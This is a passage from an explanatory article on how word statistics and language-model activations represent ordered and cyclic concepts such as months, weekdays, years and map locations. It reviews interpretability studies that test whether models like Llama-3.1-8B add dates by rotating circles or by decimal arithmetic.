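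A good score on all three controls would still not prove that the symmetry is exactly the one proposed. Suppose twelve words lie on a line, and the association between two words halves with each step between them, so that the first and last words are almost unrelated. The invariance R squared under the twelve shifts of a cycle, over the 66 pairs of different words, is 0.82, and nearly every shuffle of the words would score lower. The score is high because of the eleven pairs of neighbours, which look the same on a line as on a ring. The first and last words distinguish the two, because they are neighbours only on a ring. For the months, Prieto and colleagues found that January is more strongly correlated with December than with August, as expected on a ring but not on a line.

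## What is left of a symmetry when the scale has ends?

Years, whole numbers and places on a map have a fixed order or layout, as the months do, but they don't form a cycle. We can move every month forward by one and still have the same twelve months, but if we move every year of the twentieth century forward by ten, the last ten years land outside the century.

### A shift that some years cannot make

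In the hundred years from 1900 to 1999, a shift forward by ten sends 1900 to 1910 and 1989 to 1999, but it would take the years from 1990 onwards past the end of the range, so it works for only 90 of the years. Mathematicians call such a system a partial action. Each operation may apply to only some members of the set, and when two operations can be done in turn, they have the same effect as their combination. The combination may apply to more members than the two steps do. Shifting forward by ten and then back by ten is possible only for 1900 to 1989, while the combined shift by zero works for every year.

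We can still require invariance wherever the shift keeps both years on the scale. The entry of M* for 1903 and 1908 must then equal the entry for 1953 and 1958. A symmetric table for 100 years has 5,050 free entries, and this condition reduces them to 100, one for each interval from 0 to 99 years.

No group acting on the hundred years imposes the same condition. Apart from the identity, the only rearrangement that preserves every interval is the reversal that exchanges 1900 with 1999, and invariance under reversal alone leaves 2,550 free values. Invariance under the cyclic group Z_100 is too strong a condition, since it would make 1999 as close to 1900 as to 1998. The theorems of Storan and colleagues assume a group acting on the whole set or space, so they don't cover this case.

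### Waves that do not fit

Multiplying the table for the months by a wave gives the same wave back because every month has neighbours at the same distances on both sides. On a scale with ends, the outer words have neighbours on only one side, so the terms for shifts forward and back no longer pair up.

Four words are enough to show what happens. Suppose "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" have an entry of 1 with themselves, 0.5 with the next word, 0.25 two steps away and 0.125 three steps away (invented numbers). The entries in the row for "cold" add up to 1.875 and those for "cool" to 2.25, so the constant pattern is no longer an eigenvector. After we subtract the average, three patterns remain:

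| Pattern | Cold | Cool | Warm | Hot | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold side against hot side | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1.00 |
| Ends against middle | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Fastest variation | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0.38 |

The values 2, 1, −1, −2 lie on a sine wave that advances 60 degrees per word, so it completes two thirds of a cycle over the four words, whereas the slowest wave on a ring of four completes a full cycle. The eigenvalues are all different, so no pair of patterns forms a circle. Plotting the leading pattern against the next one puts the words on an open arc, with "cold" and "hot" at its ends.

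Karkada and colleagues solved this problem for an exponential kernel, e^(−|Δx|/σ), and a very large number of evenly spaced words on a range from −1 to 1. The exponential is convenient because a simple formula with a second derivative undoes its effect. As a result, any pattern that the table only rescales must be a wave, apart from a constant that comes from subtracting the average. The ends then determine which waves can occur. The range looks the same in reverse, so each pattern is either a sine or a cosine centred on the middle. The sines must satisfy tan k = −σk, and the cosines

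tan k = k / (1 + σ(1 + σ)k²),

where a wave with wavenumber k completes k/π cycles over the range. This result is their Proposition 3. The size of each component is √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), the same formula as for a ring, but on a ring k/π must be a whole number.

With σ = 1, the association falls to 37% of its starting value over half the range, and the formulas give:

| Component | Cycles, range with ends | Relative size | Cycles, ring | Relative size |
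|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2.02 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.52 |

The first two components trace a horseshoe. The later, smaller components add ripples in further dimensions, so a sequence of years or numbers can look like a smooth curve in two dimensions and a wavy one in three.

### Three centuries of years

Karkada and colleagues tested the formula on the years 1700 to 2020 in English Wikipedia. Some matrix entries for pairs of years are negative, so they fitted an exponential plus a constant. Subtracting the average vector removes the constant. Plotting one component against another gives the predicted open curves. In Gemma 2 2B, the activations for the prompt "In the year …" form a similar curve. They compared the shapes by eye and, as with the months, did not report an invariance score.

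The researchers chose where the scale ends in this test, since years such as 1699 also appear in text. A year's vector doesn't depend on which other years we examine, but the principal components do. The fractional waves therefore reflect the chosen range of years, not a boundary in history. Karkada and colleagues say that the general shape changes little with other start and end years.

Gemma also has an irregularity because it processes years digit by digit. Its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another. Similarity could still depend on distance alone, but only if the kernel rises again every 100 years, which an exponential kernel does not.

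### Reading the year off the vectors

If the components are waves, a weighted sum of them can approximate the year. Proposition 4 of Karkada and colleagues bounds the error when we use only the r strongest components. For a one-dimensional cycle with many words, the best weighted sum misses at most about 1.2/(r − 1) of the variation in the coordinate, or 6% with 21 components. The error falls more slowly in two dimensions, roughly as 1/√r, so halving it takes four times as many components instead of twice as many.

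To test this, they took the word vectors for 1900 to 2020, fitted a linear formula to 60 randomly chosen years, and applied it to the others, repeating this 100 times for each r. The error on the fitted years fell as they added components, and they report that it followed the predicted rate. The error on the other years peaked near r = 60, where the formula has as many weights as there are examples and can match them exactly without learning the trend.

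However, the proof covers only cycles, and years are easier to approximate with waves. On a cycle, the coordinate must jump from its highest value back to its lowest, and smooth waves reproduce a jump badly. The two waves that go round the cycle once miss 39% of the variation. A range with ends has no jump. With the waves in the table above, the first component alone misses about 5%, the first three miss about 1%, and the error shrinks roughly as 1/r³ as the number of components r grows. If the measured error falls as slowly as on a cycle, irregularities in the year vectors are the more likely reason.

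### Is every stretch of the scale alike?

Even where a shift works, writers may treat the original and shifted years differently. The curve in the Wikipedia plots has kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute them to the many articles about those wars and describe the effect as a weak breaking of the symmetry. A ten-year shift takes 1904 to 1914 and 1929 to 1939, and the years in each pair have little in common as encyclopedia subjects.

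The present is another special point. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked twelve language models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They compared the ratings with three measures of distance: the difference between the logarithms of the two years, the number of digits to change, and a measure based on the logarithm of each year's distance from 2025. The third measure fitted best in most models. Under it, 2005 and 2015 are about 15 times as far apart as 1805 and 1815.

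This is only indirect evidence against shift invariance in the ratings, because the three measures did not include the plain interval between years. The difference between logarithms is a fairly close substitute over this range, since a ten-year step at the start counts for only 1.65 times as much as one at the end. The models were also asked about similarity, which may depend on more than how often years appear together.

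Li and colleagues found related unevenness in three text-embedding models, where years in the distant past and in the future bunch together. They suggest that future years do so because few documented events distinguish them. Karkada and colleagues' range stops at 2020, so a fit to 1700–2020 and a failure on 1525–2524 are compatible.

Verb tense separates past from future too. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) gives models the opening "In 1960 there", with different years, and compares the probabilities of past-tense verbs with those of present and future ones. The preferred tense moves coherently from past to present or future as the year increases, so shifting the years would change which verbs suit them. This alone doesn't break the symmetry of M* for the years, since the verbs are outside the set, but in a full vocabulary the years near the present have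 different rows from the rest.

The decimal system singles out certain whole numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 vary at each wavelength along the number line. Every language model in the study had peaks at wavelengths of 2, 5 and 10, as did GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector. The frequencies of the numbers in the training text had the same peaks.

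Such peaks could come from a kernel that rises at intervals of ten. In that case, 13 and 23 would be as closely associated as 10 and 20, and shifts would leave the table unchanged. The peaks could also arise because round numbers are more common, a pattern that a shift by one would disturb. To separate these explanations, Fu and colleagues trained a model on text in which they had replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies. This destroyed any link between particular numbers, but the peaks remained, so frequency alone can produce them. M* divides out frequency, so its patterns need not contain these peaks even when a trained model's vectors do.

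A peak is also a poor guide to how the numbers are arranged. Fu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recover a number's last digit from its vector. The classifier scored 85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, with vectors from a transformer, the standard design for language models. It stayed at chance with vectors from an LSTM, an older design trained on the same text, although the LSTM had a larger peak at wavelength ten. The LSTM's vectors for numbers with the same last digit were too scattered for the classifier to separate them from the rest. The transformer also fell to chance when it was trained on the text with random numbers in place of the originals, so a usable arrangement needs the links between words that the replacement removed.

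### Places on a map

A map has edges in every direction, and its places are unevenly spaced. Karkada and colleagues built a table of associations between the 48 contiguous US states and had to find its patterns numerically. The entry for two states is 10·e^(−d/20), where d is the approximate distance between their centres in degrees, so the association falls to 37% of its maximum at 20 degrees, or about 2,200 kilometres.

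Requiring equally distant pairs of states to have equal entries constrains almost nothing here, because hardly any two of the 1,128 pairs are exactly the same distance apart. The data could contradict the stronger claim that a single smooth function of distance fits all the pairs, but Karkada and colleagues don't measure how closely the pairs follow such a function. They acknowledge that the similarities between states contain signals other than geography, though geography is the dominant one. Low-dimensional word vectors matched the map better than high-dimensional ones, as we would expect if many words share the geographic signal and the weaker patterns are mostly noise.

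They also calculated the shape for regular square grids with edges, one 4 × 4 and one 31 × 31. The leading components preserve the layout at the centre of the grid but distort it at the edges. In the larger grid, a slice through the surface has the same horseshoe shape as a row of years.

### What a groupoid adds

On a ring, the irreps of the cyclic group determine every component, whatever the kernel is. On a range, the only exact symmetry is reversal, which has two irreps: a pattern either stays the same or changes sign when we reverse the order. The number of cycles in each wave depends on σ, which depends on the text. Because the entries of the table depend only on distance, the kernel and the positions of the words still determine the geometry, but we have to calculate the components instead of getting them from the irreps.

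Groupoid theory formalizes symmetries that work only in places. Weinstein (1996), in *Groupoids*, introduces it with a tiled floor. An endless floor of identical rectangular tiles has infinitely many symmetries, while a real bathroom floor with the same tiles has only four, although its repeating pattern is just as plain to see. A groupoid recovers the pattern by recording moves from one point to another. Every move can be undone, and two moves combine only if one ends where the other begins.

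In the groupoid for the years 1900 to 1999, the move from 1903 to 1913 is one element, labelled "+10", and the shift by ten becomes the collection of 90 moves with that label. The groupoid has 10,000 moves, including those that stay in place. Shift invariance means that the entry of M* for two years depends only on the label of the move between them.

Only the labels on the moves restrict M*. Any hundred words have one move for each ordered pair, and Weinstein shows that the algebra built from these moves without labels is the algebra of all 100 × 100 matrices, which places no restriction on M*. The labels do restrict the table, but multiplying two such tables can break the restriction. In the table for "cold" to "hot", every word has an entry of 1 with itself. If we multiply the table by itself, this entry becomes 1.33 for "cold" and 1.56 for "cool". On a ring, the product of two invariant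 tables is also invariant, and the same set of waves diagonalizes every invariant table. On a range, the patterns that diagonalize a table generally change with the kernel.

Groupoids therefore describe the regularity of years and maps accurately, but they don't replace Proposition 3. No published study appears to have applied groupoids to word statistics.

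## Do language models compute with these symmetries?

A circle of days could help a model answer questions such as "what day is four days after Monday?", because counting forward through the week is like turning through an angle. If neighbouring days are a seventh of a turn apart, a network could store the starting day as an angle a and the number of days as an angle b, and find the answer from

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

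and the matching formula for the sine. As *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* recounts, researchers have found this "clock" algorithm in small networks trained only on modular addition. "Add four days" is then the same rotation whatever the starting day, so the network itself carries out a group action. Large language models also have circles, but the evidence that they turn them in this way is much weaker.

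### Swapping one day for another

Engels and colleagues found their circles with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If a feature fills a plane, the dictionary is likely to contain many directions within that plane. They therefore grouped directions that point in similar ways, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. They also scored each group on whether its points form a two-dimensional shape, rather than two unrelated quantities or a cluster near a line. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, not necessarily in that order. The researchers had already picked out these three by eye, and the ranking supports their choice.

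The test of whether models use the circles had 49 weekday questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", which paired each starting day with each interval from one to seven days. It also had 144 month questions, which paired each starting month with each interval from one to twelve months.

| Model | Weekdays correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
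| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 cannot do the sums even though it has the circles. Llama and Mistral can do many of the sums, but both fail when the same problem is written as plain arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

The researchers then changed the day inside the model. They fitted a linear map from the main components of the activation for the day's name to seven evenly spaced points on a circle. They used this map to replace Monday's point with, say, Thursday's, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. If the model uses the circle, it should now answer "two days from Monday" with Saturday. They made 294 swaps for the weekdays and 1,584 for the months, and measured how far the model's scores moved from the old answer towards the new one.

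In the early layers, writing a single point on the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the question. In Mistral, the researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

These swaps show that later layers read the day from the circle, but they don't show that the model adds by rotating. Once the swap has changed the day to Thursday, any method of adding that begins by looking up the day would give Saturday, including one that converts Thursday to the number 4.

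### Six months after August

Llama-3.1-8B does something close to that. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave it questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar ones about weekdays and 24-hour times, and ordinary sums of numbers up to 100. They conclude that, for the August question, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February.

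The pattern of mistakes is evidence against a rotation. A circle has no starting point, so four months after November should be as easy as four months after January. With January as 1, Llama answered every month question correctly when the month number plus the interval was 12 or less, but only 55% when it was larger. For weekdays the figures were 95% and 65%, and for hours 100% and 61%. Larger sums involve longer intervals, which could explain part of the gap. But even when the interval was no longer than one cycle, most errors came from questions that cross the start of the cycle.

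Feucht and colleagues looked for where the addition happens. They trained a method to find a small subspace of the activation, with eight dimensions for months and weekdays, whose contents can be swapped between two questions. If the subspace holds the starting month, for example, the swap should change the answer as though the question had named the other month.

At the last token, just before the multilayer perceptron (MLP) of layer 18, such swaps worked in 93% to 99% of cases for the starting month or day and for the interval. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately. Just after the MLP, a similar swap replaced the answer in 85% of cases for months and 98% for weekdays. The model had therefore already combined its inputs, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at this position until layers 22 to 25.

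They then moved activations between different kinds of question. When they put the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly. When they put the state from "six months after August" into a sum, the model completed it with 14 or 114 in more than 60% of cases and never with a month. This state also distinguishes 9 from 21, although both lead to September. Even when the model answered a month question wrongly, the patch produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

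This is the clearest evidence against Z_12 at this point in the computation. In Z_12, a shift of 9 and a shift of 21 are the same operation, so a state that represented only the shift would be the same for both.

### Circles for decimal digits

The model uses waves to add, but their lengths don't match calendar cycles such as the 7 days of a week or the 12 months of a year. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary sums and found waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. The same probes found circles in the model's states for months, weekdays and hours.

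On the wave of period 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees. August is month 8, so its angle is 288 degrees, and the angle of six is 216 degrees. These add up to 504 degrees, which is 144 degrees after subtracting a full turn. Both 4 and 14 have this angle, but they have different angles on the wave of period 20.

Twelve steps on the wave of period 10 make 1.2 turns, so January and the following January would have different angles. The wave of period 5 doesn't return to its starting angle after twelve steps either, but the wave of period 2 does. After seven steps, none of the three does. So apart from period 2, these waves are not Fourier modes of the months, and none of them is a mode of the weekdays. All six periods divide 100, so the waves are modes of Z_100, the cycle formed by the last two digits of a number. This would explain why the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14,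 because the two numbers are the same element of Z_100. Feucht and colleagues similarly suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds when it works with months.

To test whether the waves affect the answers, they changed the angles in the model's state to those of a different sum. On average, the answers moved to the corresponding month, day or hour. However, they had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal, and the effect varied between questions. For example, the intervention largely failed for "three months after January".

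They also traced the addition to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the neurons there. They tested these neurons by silencing either all the others in that MLP or only the 28. The table gives the accuracy, with the calendar and clock questions limited to intervals of at most one cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Other neurons silenced | The 28 silenced | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
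| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

Silencing the 28 neurons removes about two thirds of the accuracy above guessing for weekdays, three fifths for months and half for hours, so the model must have other ways to reach some of the answers. Accuracy is also high when these are the only neurons active in their MLP, but all the other layers are still working, so this shows only that the rest of that MLP contributes little.

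The weekday results are also less tidy than those for months. When Feucht and colleagues moved the state from a weekday question into a sum, the answers were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5, but setting the angles worked best with Saturday as 0. They say they do not understand how the model numbers the days, though they are confident that it uses the same neurons.

They did not study how the model turns 14 into February. This step matters for the group account because it is where twelve becomes equivalent to zero. The model could use a circle of months there, or it could have learned which month goes with each number. The difficulty with large sums fits the second possibility better, but nobody has tested it.

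### Seven states on a ring

Adding days is only one possible use of the circle. If points between two days also had meaning, such as a time late on Monday, every rotation could act on the circle, not only the seven whole-day shifts.

Two results suggest this. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral's activation for Monday moved slightly towards Sunday in "very early on Monday" and towards Tuesday in "very late on Monday". In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through Llama-3.1-8B's average activations for the seven days. Moving the activation along this curve at layer 28 shifted the model's preferred answer steadily from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that are not neighbours.

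Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, found stepwise changes when they moved the activation along the same kind of curve at layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." In Llama, a small movement along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect between days as at a day. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. The steps also appeared when Gupta and colleagues intervened at layer 2 on the arithmetic questions of Wurgaft and colleagues, but intervening at layer 28 gave a smooth change. They attribute the difference to the number of layers left. At layer 28 the activation is close to the output, so the model converts it into answers fairly directly, while at layer 2 many layers remain that can sharpen the boundaries between days.

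They also tested whether the model uses the ring for time of day, which lies almost entirely outside the weekday plane. Moving Wednesday halfway towards a neighbouring day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" changed Llama's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push outside the ring, in the direction that separates "late" from "early", changed it by one to two hours. The small shifts that Engels and colleagues had noticed reappeared, but they were at most about 6 degrees, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

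The gaps also don't seem to represent doubt between two days. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed at the angle of one of the days and moved towards the centre of the ring as the doubt increased.

This leaves the seven discrete shifts of Z_7, and the spacing of the days is roughly right for them. The average positions of neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, while exact symmetry would put them all 51.4 degrees apart. A rotation by 51.4 degrees would therefore miss the next day by at most about 8 degrees, and the midpoint between two days is at least 22 degrees from either. The rotated activation would probably still fall in the flat region around the correct day.

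But the seven flat regions are not evidence for the shifts themselves, because any seven words that a model keeps apart might each have a flat region, whether or not an operation leads from one to the next. Gupta and colleagues are also cautious about what the regions mean, because the causes of low sensitivity are not well understood. When they excluded the names of the days from the model's possible outputs, the pattern weakened but did not disappear.

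### Two circles and a sum between them

The studies used overlapping models but intervened at different points.

| Study | Models | Typical prompt | Place of the main intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | "Two days from Monday is" | The day's name, strongest in early layers |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | "What month is six months after August?" | The last token, layer 18 |
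| Wurgaft and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | "What day is two days after Monday?" | The last token, layer 28 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-2 XL | "On Monday, she missed her train." | The day's name, layer 2 |

The results for Llama-3.1-8B fit together if there are two circles. One, at the name of the day, stores the day in the question. The other, at the last token in the late layers, stores the answer. Between them, the model adds in decimal numbers.

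Gupta and colleagues found that, on arithmetic questions, moving the activation at the day's name produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but the success rate fell to zero by layer 22. Moving the activation at the last token did not work until layer 18, and worked 83% of the time by layer 31. Control over the answer therefore passes from the day's name to the last token at about the depth where Feucht and colleagues located the addition.

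The account is less certain for other models. Engels and colleagues studied Llama 3 and Mistral. Feucht and colleagues warn that the mechanism they found may be specific to Llama-3.1-8B.

### One map for every day

To show that Z_7 acts within the computation, an experiment would need a single fixed map T on the activations at some place in the model, with

T·h(Monday) = h(Tuesday), T·h(Tuesday) = h(Wednesday), …, T·h(Sunday) = h(Monday),

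where h is the activation for each day. The rest of the network must also treat T·h(Monday) as Tuesday, so that every answer that depends on the day changes accordingly. Applying T three times should move the answer by three days, and applying it seven times should change nothing.

None of the interventions above has this form. Engels and colleagues inserted the position of the day they wanted, and Feucht and colleagues set the angles to those of the sum they wanted. Wurgaft and colleagues, like Gupta and colleagues, moved the activation to a chosen point on a curve, which requires a different change for Monday to Tuesday than for Tuesday to Wednesday. An experimenter who knows the target can always make such a change, but T has to be the same operation whichever day it is applied to.

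In a space with thousands of dimensions, seven average activations generally span six dimensions around their centre, so some linear map can carry them into one another in any order, even if they come from seven unrelated words. Finding a matrix that moves the seven days' averages in calendar order is therefore not enough. The test becomes informative if we restrict T to the plane of the ring. A linear map of the plane, together with a shift, has six free numbers, so three pairs of neighbouring days determine it and the other four pairs can test it. A rotation by a seventh of a turn (51.4 degrees) around a known centre has no free numbers, so all seven pairs can test it.

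Such a map would also have to work in different sentences, which may be harder. When Gupta and colleagues examined weekdays in ordinary web text at layer 28, the preceding words shifted the whole ring within its plane. Their figures imply a typical shift of about 0.6 times the ring's radius. A rotation around a fixed centre would rotate this shift too, misplacing the result by about 0.5 radii. Neighbouring days are only about 0.9 radii apart, so the result would often be closer to the wrong day. The map would have to rotate the days around the ring's centre in that sentence.

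No published study appears to have applied one fixed rotation to all seven days of the week and checked whether each of the model's answers moves forward by one day.

### Heads that find the next word

The closest existing test concerns attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. A head multiplies the information by a fixed matrix, so it applies the same map to every word. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, searched for heads whose matrix turns a word into the next one in its sequence. They passed each word through the model's first MLP and the head's matrix, then checked whether the correct next word scored highest in the sequence, so "Monday" had to give "Tuesday" a higher score than any other day. The eight sequences included numbers, letters, days and months, and "Sunday" had to lead to "Monday" and "December" to "January".

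"Successor Heads: Recurring, Interpretable Attention Heads In The Wild" calls an attention head a successor head if it gives the correct next word for more than half of all the words. The paper reports such heads in versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. A single matrix that sends Monday to Tuesday and January to February meets part of the criterion for a group action.

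However, the head reads "Monday" in the form that the model uses for words in the text and writes "Tuesday" in the form that it uses for predictions, so we can't apply the matrix seven times and check that it returns to Monday. The score also counts the words of a sequence together, so a head could score well by succeeding for six days and still fail for Sunday, the only day that distinguishes a cycle from a line.

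The same matrix also handles letters and numbers, which have ends. This suggests that the head's basic operation is "next in order", a partial shift like the one for years, rather than a rotation of the week. An experiment on Pythia-1.4B also supports this. Gould and colleagues split each word's representation into two parts, one for its position in a sequence and one for the sequence it belongs to. When they combined one word's position with another word's sequence, they got the right word in every test case from the sequences they had trained on. The position of "February" would then be 2, whether or not the months form a cycle.

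The head also favours later members of a sequence over earlier ones. A cyclic shift could not have this bias, because a cycle has no earlier or later members. The head's positions have the same decimal structure that Feucht and colleagues found. For example, "2", "32", "February" and "twelve" share a feature. When Gould and colleagues replaced such features to move a month to a later position, the head gave the intended next month in 53% of cases, but the method did not work for days of the week.

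Other studies suggest that the mechanism varies between models. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) examines a head in GPT-2 Small that succeeds for 91% of number words. Given a month, the head produces the next rank instead of the next month, so its map does not send months to months. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three small models that continue sequences about equally well (76% to 81% accuracy). In two of them, OLMo and OLMoE, the leading candidates for successor heads direct at least 78% of their attention to the current word, as Gould and colleagues would expect. In Pythia 1B, the leading candidate directs 91% to the previous word and only 7% to the current one. These figures only measure attention, so they don't show whether any of the three models applies one fixed map to the days.
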